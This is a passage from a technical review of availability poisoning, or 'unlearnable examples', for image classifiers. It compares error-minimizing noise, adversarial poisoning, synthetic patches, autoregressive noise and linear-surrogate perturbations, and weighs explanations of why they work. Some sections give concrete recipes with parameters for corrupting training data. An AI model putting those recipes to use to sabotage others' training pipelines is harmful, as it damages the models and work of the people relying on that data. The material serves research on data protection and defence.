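However, a shared pattern is easier to find and remove. If someone averages thousands of pictures of one class, the photographs blur together while the pattern stays at full strength. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* that a single leaked original is also enough, because subtracting it from its published version gives the perturbation for every other image in the class.

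Huang and colleagues computed noise on a ResNet-18, added it to every CIFAR-10 training image with ε = 8/255, and trained four architectures for 60 epochs each. The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent.

| Victim | Clean data | Sample-wise noise | Class-wise noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 91.27 | 29.00 | 16.93 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.77 | 19.93 | 16.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.42 | 18.89 | 13.45 |
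| DenseNet-121 | 95.04 | 20.25 | 14.71 |

Sample-wise noise leaves more accuracy than class-wise noise in every row, and the gap widens with more classes. On CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from about 71% with clean training data to 14.81% with sample-wise noise and 3.95% with class-wise noise. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the accuracies were 12.20% and 2.70%, but the noise bound there was twice as large, at 16/255.

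Class-wise noise computed on one dataset can protect another. Huang and colleagues computed patterns on ImageNet and matched the classes by eye, using Siamese cats for "cat" and oxen for "deer". When they added these patterns to CIFAR-10, the accuracy of three networks fell to around 10%. The patterns can also work when they cover only part of the image. A class-wise pattern of 16 by 16 pixels, placed at a random position in each image, reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 19.19%. A pattern of 8 by 8 pixels had little effect, leaving accuracy at 87.23%.

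### Random noise

To check whether the optimization matters, Huang and colleagues also drew noise at random from the permitted range. The network still learned to classify clean images almost as usual when every training image had its own random noise, but clean accuracy collapsed when all images of a class shared one random pattern, especially after the 15th pass through the training data. The changes were the same size in both cases, but a shared pattern identifies the class perfectly, while noise drawn separately for each image has nothing in common with the noise on other images of the class.

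A victim can avoid much of the damage from class-wise random noise by stopping training early, at around the 15th pass, before the network depends on the pattern. This requires some clean test images. Early stopping didn't help against error-minimizing noise, which kept accuracy low throughout training.

The effect of class-wise random noise also depends on the network and the strength of the noise. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) limited the Euclidean length of each perturbation to 1 instead of bounding each colour value. A perturbation of this length, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by about 4.6 brightness steps, though an uneven one can change single values by more. Random class patterns of this length left a ResNet-18 with 18.45% accuracy and a DenseNet with 9.96%, but a VGG-19 still reached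 81.98% and an EfficientNet 86.89%. At half the length, the ResNet-18 reached 93.76%, about as high as on clean data. The patterns described next also need no surrogate, but their designers gave them a structure that networks were meant to learn quickly.

### Patches that a linear classifier can separate

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products to get a score for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. Data are linearly separable if such a classifier can get every example right. Yu and colleagues suspected that this property was enough to make perturbations harmful, and built patterns that are linearly separable by construction.

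For CIFAR-10, each pattern starts as 25 numbers, or a point in 25-dimensional space. Each class has its own corner of a cube in that space. For each image, the program draws a random point near its class's corner, with a differently shaped cloud of points for each class. It turns each number into a uniform block of 8 by 8 pixels, arranges the blocks in a five-by-five grid and crops the grid to the size of the image. Finally, it scales the pattern down to a Euclidean length of 1.30, equivalent to a typical change of six brightness steps, and adds it to the image.

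Generating patterns for the whole dataset took less than three seconds on a single processor core. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images classified 13.54% of the clean test images correctly, compared with 94.69% after training on clean data. Accuracy was 10.6% for a DenseNet-121 and 28.3% for a VGG-11. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 9.0%. The patterns were made without using any photograph or network, so their effect can't come from features of real objects.

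The blocks were necessary. When Yu and colleagues drew a separate number for every pixel, the patterns were still linearly separable but test accuracy stayed high, so linear separability was not sufficient by itself in this experiment. Their explanation is that the blocks make neighbouring pixels alike, as in natural images, which helps the pattern survive the random crops and flips that victims apply during training. If a crop shifts the image by two pixels, most of an eight-pixel block still overlaps its old position, whereas fine-grained noise no longer lines up at all.

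### Autoregressive noise

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues designed patterns for convolutional networks, whose first layer slides small filters across the image. In autoregressive noise, each value is a fixed linear combination of neighbouring values that come before it. With a window of 3 by 3 pixels, the value in the bottom right corner depends on the other eight:

$$z_t = \beta_1 z_{t-1} + \beta_2 z_{t-2} + \dots + \beta_8 z_{t-8}$$

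Here z_t is the new value, z_{t−1} is its neighbour to the left, and the count continues backwards, row by row, to z_{t−8} in the top left corner. The coefficients β₁ to β₈ add up to 1. The left-hand grid below shows one of the published sets, rounded to three decimals, and the right-hand grid shows eight values made up for this example:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.159 & 0.266 & 0.176 \\ 0.003 & -0.024 & 0.346 \\ 0.014 & 0.059 & \cdot \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \\ -1 & 1 & z_t \end{pmatrix}$$

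Multiplying each value by the coefficient in the same position gives

$$z_t = 0.159 + 0.532 - 0.176 + 0 - 0.024 + 0.692 - 0.014 + 0.059 \approx 1.23$$

The window then moves one pixel to the right, and the 1.23 becomes one of the eight known values. To start, the program fills the first two rows and columns with random numbers, which it later crops away. It then scales the finished pattern to a Euclidean length of 1. Each class has three sets of coefficients, one per colour, so CIFAR-10 needs 30 sets. All images in a class use the same coefficients, but their patterns differ because each starts from different random numbers. Averaging the images of a class therefore doesn't expose the patterns the way it would expose a class-wise perturbation.

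A convolutional network can detect that rule with a single filter that holds the eight coefficients and has −1 in the last position. The filter's output is zero at every position in the pattern, as in the example, where it is 1.23 − 1.23 = 0. Noise made with another class's coefficients generally produces other values. Because the coefficients add up to 1, the filter also gives zero on a uniform patch of sky, so plain backgrounds don't change its output. Making the noise fainter also leaves the output at zero, because the output scales with the noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the parameters of a three-layer network by hand along these lines, and it classified the bare noise patterns without error.

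Autoregressive noise added to all CIFAR-10 training images reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.62% to 11.75%. Noise generated with the same coefficients lowered accuracy to 6.77% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and to 11.65% on STL-10, whose images are three times as wide and high. The accuracy of a vision transformer, which doesn't slide small filters across the image as a convolutional network does, fell to 19.66%. With noise of half the length, the ResNet-18 reached only 14.28%, compared with 48.07% for error-minimizing noise of that same length.

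The pattern is less suited to the usual limit on how much each colour value can change. Clipping the largest values would break the linear rule, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues scaled down the whole pattern until its largest value was 8/255. This made most of the noise fainter, and accuracy rose to 20.49%.

### Perturbations built with linear classifiers

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues returned to surrogates but used the simplest kind. Their method, Perturbation-Induced Linearization, needs one linear classifier. For CIFAR-10, this has 3,072 × 10 = 30,720 weights, compared with about 11 million parameters in a ResNet-18. The method has three steps:

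1. Train the linear classifier h on the clean images for 30 iterations.
2. Start each δ as random noise within the bound and take 30 signed-gradient steps to reduce

$$0.9\; \ell\big(h(\delta),\, y\big) + 0.1\; \mathrm{KL}\big(h(x-\delta)\,\|\,\text{uniform}\big)$$

while clipping δ to the range from −8/255 to 8/255.

3. Publish x − δ with the original label.

The first term is small when the classifier can identify the class from the perturbation alone. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the classifier gives all ten classes a probability of 10%, so this term hides the features in the photograph that a linear classifier could use. Without any perturbation, those features let a linear classifier get about 40% of CIFAR-10 right.

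Step 3 subtracts δ, and because h is linear, this lowers its score for the correct class. The published image therefore tends to be harder for h to classify correctly than the original, as in adversarial poisoning, even though the program minimizes a loss on δ. The victim model trains on images labeled "cat" that contain a pattern that lowers h's score for "cat", and it learns to associate that pattern with the label.

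A ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 12.77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, down from 92.11% on clean data, and the four other architectures reached between 14.05% and 20.32%. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 fell from 72.70% to 2.11%, and on a 100-class ImageNet subset from 66.00% to 2.26%. Most of the effect comes from the first term, since accuracy was 13.12% with that term alone and 90.71% with only the second term, which is meant to hide the real features.

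Liu and colleagues also measured how long several methods take to perturb CIFAR-10, and how accurate a ResNet-18 is after training on the perturbed images with ordinary crops and flips. When trained on clean images, it reached 91.45% accuracy.

| Method | Surrogate | Time | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patches | None | 2.5 seconds | 23.92% |
| Perturbation-Induced Linearization | Linear classifier | 41 seconds | 12.87% |
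| Error-minimizing noise | Deep network | 28 minutes | 24.82% |
| Autoregressive noise | None | 4.2 hours | 17.57% |
| Self-Ensemble Protection | Snapshots of a deep network | 7.4 hours | 8.94% |
| Adversarial poisoning (permuted) | Deep network | 11.2 hours | 19.11% |

The linear method is about 40 times as fast as error-minimizing noise and almost 1,000 times as fast as adversarial poisoning. The exact ratios depend on the code and hardware. Yu and colleagues measured 58 minutes for error-minimizing noise and 68 minutes for adversarial poisoning, a much smaller gap than those ratios imply. Small differences in accuracy don't mean much, since a separate test of the linear method with the same settings left 15.98% accuracy instead of 12.87%. Even with generous allowances for such variation, an attacker clearly doesn't need a deep surrogate or hours of computation to bring a network trained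 from scratch close to chance.

### Perturbations for pretrained networks

All these results are for victims who start from random parameters. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested victims who load a network pretrained on ImageNet and freeze its early layers, so that training changes only the later ones. With error-minimizing noise, a ResNet-18 reached 18.47% accuracy when trained from scratch and 65.19% when trained this way. With autoregressive noise, accuracy rose from 13.91% to 64.05%. Their explanation is that the early layers of a pretrained network respond mainly to the coarse structures of natural images, so the perturbations, which are mostly finer detail, fade before they reach the layers that can still learn.

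Their remedy keeps the min-min loop but changes how the surrogate trains. Each surrogate step penalises differences between the surrogate's early-layer activations on the perturbed image and those of a frozen pretrained network on the clean image. The penalty compares the activations' Gram matrices, which record how strongly each pair of feature channels is active together. This keeps the surrogate's early layers similar to pretrained ones. The perturbation then has to lower the loss through such layers, which favours patterns that pass through them.

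With this change, the pretrained ResNet-18 reached 32.96% test accuracy, about half its accuracy with error-minimizing noise. When trained from scratch, it reached 12.34%, so the perturbation is still considerably weaker against a pretrained network.

*When Priors Backfire* (2026) departs further by using perturbations that lead the surrogate towards a wrong label. The method simulates several training steps to predict how a perturbation will affect what the surrogate learns, and it moves from easy wrong labels to harder ones. The aim is to break the link that a pretrained network already makes between an image and its true class, so that the network has to rely on the perturbation instead.

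### A signal that predicts the label

Error-minimizing noise and adversarial poisoning optimize opposite objectives, but both produce perturbations that a linear classifier can largely separate by label. Yu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the perturbations alone, each labeled with the label of its image. It fitted 100% of the error-minimizing perturbations. For adversarial poisoning, it fitted 91.5% of the perturbations from the true-label version and 100% of those from the permuted version. A linear classifier trained on clean photographs fitted only 49.9% of them.

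Sample-wise noise differs from image to image, but even a linear classifier can identify the class from it. This corrects part of the original account by Huang and colleagues, who believed that the noise had no explicit correlation with the label and worked because networks do not learn from images whose loss is already low.

Both families of perturbations therefore add a signal that predicts the label during training. Error-minimizing noise, synthetic patches and autoregressive noise are absent from clean test images, so a network that relies on them has little information to classify with, and its accuracy falls towards 10%. The features that adversarial poisoning adds do occur in clean images, but in those of another class. A network that has learned frog features under the label "cat" will tend to call real frogs cats, so its accuracy can fall below random guessing.

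## Why a network trained on perturbed images fails on clean ones

Training on poisoned images appears to succeed. Fowl and colleagues trained five architectures on adversarially poisoned CIFAR-10 images, and each classified more than 99.9% of those images correctly. A ResNet-18 reached 99.99%, but it classified only 6.16% of the clean originals of the same 50,000 photographs correctly, almost exactly its score on new test images. The other four networks scored between 6% and 11% on the originals.

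These figures rule out some simple explanations. Failed training isn't the cause, because the networks trained almost perfectly, even though TensorClog and error-minimizing noise were designed to stop networks from training on the images. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the results either, since an overfitted network does well on the photographs it has memorized and badly on new ones, whereas these networks fail on both when the perturbation is missing. A slight mismatch between training and test images isn't enough by itself, since random noise of the same strength lowers accuracy by only a few points. The networks must have learned something from the content of the perturbations.

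### Features of the wrong class

Fowl and colleagues propose that the perturbations in adversarial poisoning contain real features of the wrong class, faint patterns that people overlook but that help a network recognize that class in ordinary photographs. The victim network learns to associate these patterns with the label of the image they were added to.

If this is right, the victim's mistakes should follow the attacker's choice of targets. Fowl and colleagues tested this with the permuted version of the attack, in which every class has one fixed target. They compared the surrogate's predictions on the perturbed images with the victim's predictions on clean test images and found the same pairs of classes in both. For example, the surrogate classified perturbed cats as frogs, and the victim classified clean frogs as cats. The victim started from its own random parameters, so it can only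 have learned these pairings from the images and their labels.

A stronger test changes the labels but not the perturbed images. Fowl and colleagues adapted it from a 2019 study of adversarial examples by Ilyas and colleagues. They gave each perturbed image the label that the surrogate assigned to it, so a dog that the surrogate classified as a cat was labelled "cat". To a person, nearly the whole dataset would look mislabelled. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on it classified 78.98% of clean test images correctly, compared with 6.25% when trained with the original labels. Accuracy was 75.69% when each label was the surrogate's full list of class probabilities instead of a single class.

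Some of this gain might come from the new labels themselves. They were assigned by a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, so they could pass on some of what that network learned, whatever the pictures contain. To test this, Fowl and colleagues labelled SVHN pictures of house numbers with the CIFAR-10 surrogate's predictions and trained new networks on them. The ResNet-18 classified 30.19% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the best of the five architectures classified 40.71%. These results are three to four times the chance level, so the labels do carry some information on their own. They are still far below 79%, so the rest of the gain must come from the perturbed CIFAR-10 images.

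In a last variation, they relabelled the permuted images and then deleted every photograph of a cat. The only images labelled "cat" were aeroplanes with cat features added, but the trained network could recognize real cats. It couldn't recognize real frogs, because the deleted cats had been the only images labelled "frog". It tended to call frogs "truck", the label on the perturbed photographs of frogs in its training set. The network had evidently learned the visible frog along with the faint truck features, since both predicted the label "truck".

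These experiments change the labels or the training set and observe the result, so they are better evidence of a cause than a similarity between successful attacks would be. Their results also fit the earlier finding that adversarially trained surrogates produce weak poisons, since such surrogates rely less on faint features. But the experiments covered only adversarial poisoning. Synthetic patches and autoregressive noise do similar damage without containing any features of real objects.

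### A shortcut to the label

A more general explanation is that the perturbation is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is absent or misleading at test time. Shortcuts also occur naturally. For example, Yu and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognize cows in pictures without grass because the cows in their training photographs stood on grass. They argue that availability attacks add such a feature deliberately, and that networks learn it because it is linearly separable.

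As evidence, Yu and colleagues showed that a linear classifier could fit more than 90% of the perturbations from every attack they examined. They scored the classifier on the patterns it had trained on, but it could not have reached scores near 100% by memorization, because 3,072 weights per class are far too few to memorize 50,000 unrelated patterns. They also considered whether the surrogate was responsible for this result, since most surrogates use the ReLU activation function, which makes a network piecewise linear. When the researchers replaced ReLU with the smooth tanh function, a linear classifier still fitted between 92.7% and 100% of the new perturbations.

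The attacks that Yu and colleagues examined all worked, and all used separable perturbations, but this is only a correlation. To test whether separability causes the failure, they made synthetic patches that were separable by design, and accuracy fell to 13.54%.

Liu and colleagues added perturbations from randomly chosen training images to clean test images and checked whether the trained network predicted the perturbation's label. It did so 99.52% of the time with autoregressive noise and 96.36% of the time with their own linear method, so the photograph had almost no effect on these networks' predictions when a familiar perturbation was present. With robust error-minimizing noise, a variant computed on an adversarially trained surrogate, the network predicted the perturbation's label only 17.97% of the time, although it had also failed on clean images. This network seems to have learned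 something that depends on the perturbation and its original photograph together.

Autoregressive noise is a different kind of exception, because it works without being linearly separable. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) repeated the separability measurement on eleven sets of perturbations. A linear classifier fitted almost all the patterns in ten of them, but only 39.58% of the autoregressive ones, fewer than the 53.88% of clean photographs it fitted. A ResNet-18 trained on autoregressive images still scored only 13.77%. It is less clear whether linear separability is sufficient for an attack to work. Yu and colleagues conclude from the synthetic patches that it is, but in their test, separable patterns without the uniform blocks left accuracy high when the victim used random crops and flips.

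Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that effective perturbations are simple in a broader sense. The linear rule in autoregressive noise is hard for a classifier with a fixed weight per pixel to find, but a convolutional network can detect it with one small filter. If this is right, a pattern should harm only networks for which it is simple. Accuracy figures in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* support this. The table gives clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The first two networks are fully connected and have no sliding filters, and LeNet-5 is a small, early convolutional network.

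| Victim | Clean data | Error-minimizing | Adversarial poisoning | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, fully connected | 56.15 | 32.50 | 55.78 | 56.75 |
| Three layers, fully connected | 62.12 | 28.54 | 61.03 | 62.02 |
| LeNet-5 | 80.68 | 26.30 | 31.38 | 73.33 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.45 | 24.17 | 11.21 | 17.41 |

Autoregressive noise had no effect on the fully connected networks. Adversarial poisoning hardly affected them either, which is more surprising, because Yu and colleagues found that a two-layer network fits at least 99.9% of those perturbations when trained on them alone. But a victim is trained on perturbations added to photographs, and a pattern that is easy to classify by itself can still be hard for a simple network to pick out from the photograph underneath. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, a linear classifier fitted 99.37% of images with error-minimizing noise,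 but only 56.96% of adversarially poisoned images and 48.13% of autoregressive ones, compared with 47.99% of clean images.

The same paper also objects that if the perturbations were only linear shortcuts, linear classifiers should lose the most accuracy. But linear classifiers trained on perturbed images still classified between 32% and 37% of clean test images correctly, compared with 39.13% after training on clean data. With error-minimizing noise, a ResNet-18 reached only 24.17%, while the linear classifier reached 32.09%. The shortcut explanation is consistent with these results if deep networks are better at exploiting faint patterns, but linear separability alone doesn't predict them.

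Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that the perturbations make a deep network behave more like a linear one, which reduces its capacity to learn complicated features. As a proxy for linearity, they measured how much a network's accuracy drops when each test image is changed by one small step in the direction that raises the loss. They compared networks trained on half-perturbed data with networks trained only on clean data. For all eight perturbation methods they tried, the drop was larger with the perturbed data, by between 9.6 and 25.4 points at a step of 1/255.

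This sensitivity is weaker evidence than the transplanted perturbations. A network that has learned to respond to faint patterns will be sensitive to faint changes whether or not it is close to linear. Greater sensitivity can also occur without the failure it is supposed to explain. When half of the data carried the perturbations of Liu and colleagues, the network was much more sensitive but still classified 89.73% of clean test images correctly.

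### Shared information between clean and perturbed features

*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* proposes a common measure for all these attacks. It divides a network into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer, which turns those numbers into class scores. Let Z be the features of a clean image and Z′ the features of its perturbed version. Their mutual information is

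$$I(Z;Z') = H(Z) - H(Z \mid Z')$$

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z, and H(Z | Z′) is the uncertainty that remains once Z′ is known. The mutual information is zero if the perturbed features give no information about the clean ones, and it grows as they give more. According to the paper, attacks work by reducing this mutual information.

Mutual information is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers, so the paper projects both sets of features onto 2,000 random directions, estimates the mutual information in each direction by sorting the values into 100 bins, and averages the results. Three other estimators gave different values but a similar trend. The table shows some results for a ResNet-18. It includes Transferable Unlearnable Examples, an attack designed to work against several ways of training, and MI-UE, the attack the paper derives from its theory.

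| Perturbation | Clean test accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45% | 0.712 |
| Random noise | 94.11% | 0.675 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 24.17% | 0.640 |
| Autoregressive noise | 17.41% | 0.562 |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | 11.25% | 0.609 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 11.21% | 0.587 |
| MI-UE | 9.95% | 0.497 |

Across ten kinds of perturbation, the rank correlation between the loss of accuracy and the loss of mutual information is 0.78, where 1 would mean that both rank the methods in the same order. For linear separability, the correlation with accuracy loss is 0.03 when measured on the perturbations alone and 0.28 when measured on the perturbed images. The 0.78 depends partly on including random noise, which does no damage, and MI-UE, which was designed to lower mutual information. Without these two, the published figures for the other eight give a correlation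 of 0.57. The 0.03 is weak evidence about separability because seven of the nine attacks in that comparison score above 92%, so the ranking depends on small differences near the maximum.

The paper also compares networks of different depth. With error-minimizing noise, the loss of mutual information grows from 0.037 for a linear classifier to 0.072 for a ResNet-18, while the loss of accuracy grows from 7 points to 70. The proposed reason is that a linear classifier uses the pixels themselves as features, so a small bound on the pixels also limits how far the features can change, whereas each layer of a deep network can amplify the change. This would explain why a ResNet-18 ends up less accurate than a linear classifier. Extra layers make little difference in networks that are already deep, with accuracy falling only from 24.17% for ResNet-18 to 23.32% for ResNet-152.

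A theorem in the paper connects mutual information to error:

$$R_{\text{clean}} \le R_{\text{perturbed}} - 4\,I(Z;Z') + 4\,H(Y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(Z,Z')$$

R is the expected error on clean or perturbed images, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and d measures how different clean and perturbed features are for the classifiers under consideration. The proof assumes that the clean features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that a perturbation adds a Gaussian shift with enough spread. It also assumes that averaging a clean image with a perturbed one produces features at least as uncertain as the average of their separate features. Even if these assumptions hold, the inequality gives only an upper limit on clean error. Lower mutual information raises that limit, but the actual error can stay far below it.

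The attack is based on a second theorem, which gives an upper bound on the mutual information that falls as the perturbed features of each class move closer together. The theorem assumes that these features are close to Gaussian. The paper also treats the remaining uncertainty about Z′ given Z as constant, although it depends on the images, which the attack changes. MI-UE follows the alternating procedure of error-minimizing noise but uses a different loss for the perturbations, which makes the features of images in the same class more similar and those of images in different classes less similar. With ε = 8/255, accuracy fell to 9.95% on CIFAR-10, 1.17% on CIFAR-100 and 1.03% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, all about the level of random guessing. With ε = 4/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still only 10.49%.

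MI-UE is a very effective attack, but its success doesn't settle why such attacks work, because the shortcut explanation would also have predicted it. Perturbations that gather each class into a tight cluster also make the class very easy to identify, and a linear classifier fits 99.91% of the images that MI-UE has perturbed. A more direct test added a penalty on estimated mutual information to existing attacks, which lowered accuracy from 24.17% to 15.62% under error-minimizing noise and from 11.21% to 10.01% under adversarial poisoning. However, the penalty may also change the perturbations in other ways.

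One result counts against reduced mutual information as the cause. When the victim used adversarial training, error-minimizing noise reduced mutual information by 0.073, as much as in ordinary training, but accuracy was within a point of the level reached with clean data. Low mutual information may also largely be another way of describing the failure, since a network that fits perturbed images and fails on their originals must represent the two differently. The experiments with relabelled images and transplanted perturbations explain more because they identify what the network has learned.

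### Useful features behind the shortcut

A network that relies on the shortcut to classify images may still have learned to recognize real objects. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this by freezing everything in a poisoned ResNet-18 except its last layer, which they retrained on 5,000 clean images. The last layer can only recombine the features it receives, so high accuracy after retraining means the earlier layers had already learned useful features. They repeated the test after each pass through the poisoned training data and recorded the best result. For comparison, they retrained the last layer of a network whose other parameters were random.

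| Earlier layers trained on | Best accuracy after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random parameters) | 35.97% |
| Class-wise error-minimizing noise | 34.09% |
| Sample-wise error-minimizing noise | 39.56% |
| Synthetic patches | 43.31% |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.73% |
| Class-wise random noise | 66.79% |
| Adversarial poisoning (permuted) | 69.99% |

Networks trained on adversarially poisoned images learned a good deal about real objects, and their features kept improving throughout training while their accuracy stayed below chance. This is expected under the wrong-class-features explanation, in which the victim learns real features but attaches them to the wrong labels. Retraining the last layer on 5,000 clean images corrects many of these attachments. It isn't an attractive way to recover accuracy, because Fowl and colleagues got 82.30% by training a network from scratch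 on the same number of clean images, a tenth of CIFAR-10.

With autoregressive noise and class-wise random noise, useful features appeared in the first few passes and then deteriorated as the network came to rely on the artificial pattern. With error-minimizing noise, hardly any appeared. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had suggested a reason when they introduced autoregressive noise: a network quickly learns a pattern that is easy to fit, but may learn a complicated one only after it has learned useful content. Once the easy pattern produces the right label with high probability, the gradients shrink and the network is unlikely to learn much else. Huang and colleagues were therefore partly right that error-minimizing noise leaves little to learn, even though the network does learn the noise.

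Other measurements separate the two families in the same way. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) measured how much the training loss can change when the parameters of one layer move a short distance. The loss changed much less in networks trained on most kinds of unlearnable examples, except adversarial poisoning, than in networks trained on clean data, so small updates had little effect. These are correlations, and the flat loss could result from the network finding the shortcut early instead of causing the failure.

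Pretraining can keep a network from depending on the shortcut. *When Priors Backfire* reports experiments in which networks pretrained on ImageNet were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, with all layers trainable. When the training images carried error-minimizing noise, a ResNet-18 reached 61.82% accuracy and a VGG-11 80.90%, compared with 84.10% and 88.39% after training on clean images. When the experimenters replaced the ResNet-18's pretrained layers with randomly initialized ones, a few at a time, accuracy fell steadily towards that of a network trained from scratch. The perturbed images were the same throughout, so they must still contain enough visible content to connect objects with labels. A pretrained network already has features that respond to this content, while a randomly initialized network learns the added pattern first.

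How useful the shortcut is also depends on the task. Ye and colleagues trained networks on perturbed images from Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes, to classify scenes, find keypoints, estimate depth and segment images. The perturbations did little harm, especially to segmentation. A pattern that identifies an image's class doesn't show where one object ends and another begins, so a network must use the photograph itself to find those boundaries. Ye and colleagues add that the tasks may also interfere with one another when a single network learns them all, which would make any one shortcut less useful.

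## How accuracy falls with the fraction of images altered

When every training image is perturbed, a network trained from scratch can rely on the added pattern without increasing its training error, but this is no longer true when a modest number of the images are clean. In Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with sample-wise error-minimizing noise, a ResNet-18 classified 19.93% of clean test images correctly when all 50,000 training images were noisy, and 86.85% when 40,000 were noisy and 10,000 were clean.

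### The clean remainder as a baseline

An accuracy of 86.85% is about eight points below the 94.95% that the same network reaches on fully clean data. Some of the drop comes from having only 10,000 clean images instead of 50,000, which would lower accuracy even without the altered images. The fairer comparison is therefore with a network trained on those 10,000 clean images alone. The altered images do harm only if adding them lowers accuracy below that network's, and they are merely useless if accuracy stays the same.

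Huang and colleagues made this comparison for error-minimizing noise, and Fowl and colleagues made it for adversarial poisoning. Both used a ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255. The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent.

| Perturbation | Poison fraction | Clean remainder alone | Mixture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 20% | 93.75 | 94.38 | +0.63 |
| Error-minimizing | 40% | 92.56 | 93.10 | +0.54 |
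| Error-minimizing | 60% | 89.77 | 91.90 | +2.13 |
| Error-minimizing | 80% | 84.30 | 86.85 | +2.55 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 20% | 93.90 | 93.65 | −0.25 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 50% | 92.48 | 92.20 | −0.28 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 80% | 87.90 | 88.23 | +0.33 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 90% | 82.30 | 85.34 | +3.04 |

With error-minimizing noise, keeping the altered images gave slightly higher accuracy than discarding them at every one of these fractions. Class-wise noise gave nearly the same figures. Part of the gain may come from longer training. Huang and colleagues trained for 60 passes on CIFAR-10, and when 80% of the images are altered, a pass through the full set has five times as many steps as a pass through the clean images alone.

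Adversarial poisoning slightly lowered accuracy when most images were clean and raised it when few were. Fowl and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet, where adding the poisoned images lowered accuracy by 1.59 points at a poison fraction of 50% and raised it by 2.63 points at 90%. They conclude that the poisoned images don't significantly improve on the clean data alone. That is fair for most of their results, but the three-point gain on CIFAR-10 at 90% is about thirty times their reported uncertainty. A likely reason for the gain is that a victim with only 5,000 clean images can learn a lot from the visible content of 45,000 more, even when those carry misleading features.

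The baseline is also needed to compare attacks across papers. With 80% of the images altered, adversarial poisoning was a slightly stronger attack than error-minimizing noise relative to the clean remainder. It left 88.23% accuracy, compared with 87.90% from training on the clean remainder alone. Error-minimizing noise left 86.85%, compared with 84.30% from the clean remainder. Accuracy was lower with error-minimizing noise because the two groups trained their networks differently.

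These results are acceptable to a data owner, since the altered images they publish contribute little to the network's accuracy. Huang and colleagues make this point with learning curves for a training set in which 80% of the images are altered. A network trained only on the altered images stays at low accuracy, while the curves for the clean 20% and for the full set run close together, so the altered images are still unlearnable and the high accuracy comes from the clean ones.

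A saboteur who alters only some of the images lowers accuracy only slightly. Altering 20,000 of the 50,000 images with error-minimizing noise lowers accuracy from 94.95% to 93.10%, a loss of 1.85 points. Deleting the same 20,000 images would lower it by 2.39 points.

### Why a few clean images expose the pattern

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a classifier can go from relying on a pattern to nearly ignoring it when only a few per cent of the images lack it. Suppose that there are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and that a classifier sees two numbers for each image. The number a measures the real content and the number b measures the attacker's pattern:

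$$a = S\,y + n_1, \qquad b = \begin{cases} E\,y + n_2 & \text{in an altered image} \\ n_2 & \text{in a clean image} \end{cases}$$

The noise terms n₁ and n₂ are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The real signal has strength S = 2, the pattern has strength E = 10, and a fraction α of the training images contain the pattern.

A least-squares linear classifier computes the score w₁a + w₂b and predicts the class from its sign. Training chooses the weights that minimize the average squared difference between the score and y. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

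$$(1+S^2)\,w_1 + \alpha S E\, w_2 = S, \qquad \alpha S E\, w_1 + (1+\alpha E^2)\,w_2 = \alpha E$$

Let m = Sw₁ + αEw₂, which is the average of the score times the label over the training data. Substituting m into both equations turns them into

$$w_1 = (1-m)\,S, \qquad w_2 = (1-m)\,k, \qquad k = \frac{\alpha E}{1+\alpha(1-\alpha)E^2}$$

The factor 1 − m is positive and the same in both weights, so it doesn't affect the sign of the score, and the classifier in effect computes Sa + kb. On a clean test image of class +1, b is pure noise. The quantity Sa + kb then has a mean of S² and a variance of S² + k², and it is positive with probability

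$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S^2}{\sqrt{S^2+k^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By symmetry, the accuracy is the same for the other class.

| Fraction altered, α | Weight on the pattern, k | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 65.3% |
| 0.99 | 4.97 | 77.2% |
| 0.95 | 1.65 | 93.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 96.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 97.4% |
| 0 | 0 | 97.7% |

The denominator of k is the variance of b within one class. When every image carries the pattern, b is close to 10 throughout class +1, with a variance of 1, so it predicts the label far better than a does. A clean image in that class has a b near 0, ten standard deviations from the others. If 1% of the images are clean, the variance rises to 1.99 and the weight on the pattern falls by about half. With 5% clean images, the variance is 5.75 and the weight is about a sixth of its original value. The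 weight falls because a classifier that relied on b would make a large error on every clean image, and squaring the errors gives large ones more influence on the fit.

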